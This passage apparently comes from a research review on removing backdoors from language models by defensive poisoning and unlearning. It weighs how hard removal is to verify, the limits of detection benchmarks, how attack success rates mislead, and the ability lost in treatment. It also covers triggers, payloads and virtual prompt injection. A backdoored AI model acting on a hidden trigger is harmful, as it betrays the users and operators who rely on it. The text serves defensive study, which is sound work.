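In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the original trigger and could test it afterwards. A real defender can test only the backdoor they planted themselves, and its disappearance doesn't guarantee that the original is gone too. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' unlearning runs, the defensive payload fell to 2% or less, but in five of them the original backdoor remained at 5% or more.

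Scanning the model again after trying to remove a backdoor might help, but if the scanner found nothing beforehand, a second clean scan doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on their features to recognise triggered prompts as they arrive. On backdoors it had not seen, its average ROC-AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81 depending on the model, which is too low to prove that a backdoor has been removed.

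Even when testers know the trigger, attack success rate can overstate how well a backdoor has been removed. If the payload is a fixed refusal, a test that searches for the exact words will count a reworded refusal as a successful removal. The model may also produce incoherent text instead of the payload, as Zhang and colleagues' models did. A fair test would check both that the payload is absent and that the model gives a good answer when the trigger is present.

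Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. This is another reason for caution, though only by analogy, because knowledge and backdoors are different targets. The finding is consistent with the traces of the trigger that Huang and colleagues saw with the J-lens.

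The loss of ordinary ability is easier to measure, provided the tests resemble real use. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. Huang and colleagues measured task completion instead and found that unlearning with the simpler method lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. Planting a backdoor can do much more harm. Some of the agents that Huang and colleagues backdoored completed almost no ordinary tasks, and a defender who plants a backdoor runs the same risk.

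Defensive poisoning could be worth using even if nobody can confirm that it worked. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded agent contains a backdoor, and that the treatment removes seven backdoors out of eight, as it did in those 40 runs. Treating the model would lower the chance to about 1.25%. The model would lose some ordinary ability whether or not it had a backdoor, and the company's estimate would depend on the attacker's backdoor resembling the ones that researchers planted. That is especially doubtful for virtual prompt injection, because none of the four studies that planted and unlearned backdoors used a topic of conversation as a trigger in its main experiments.
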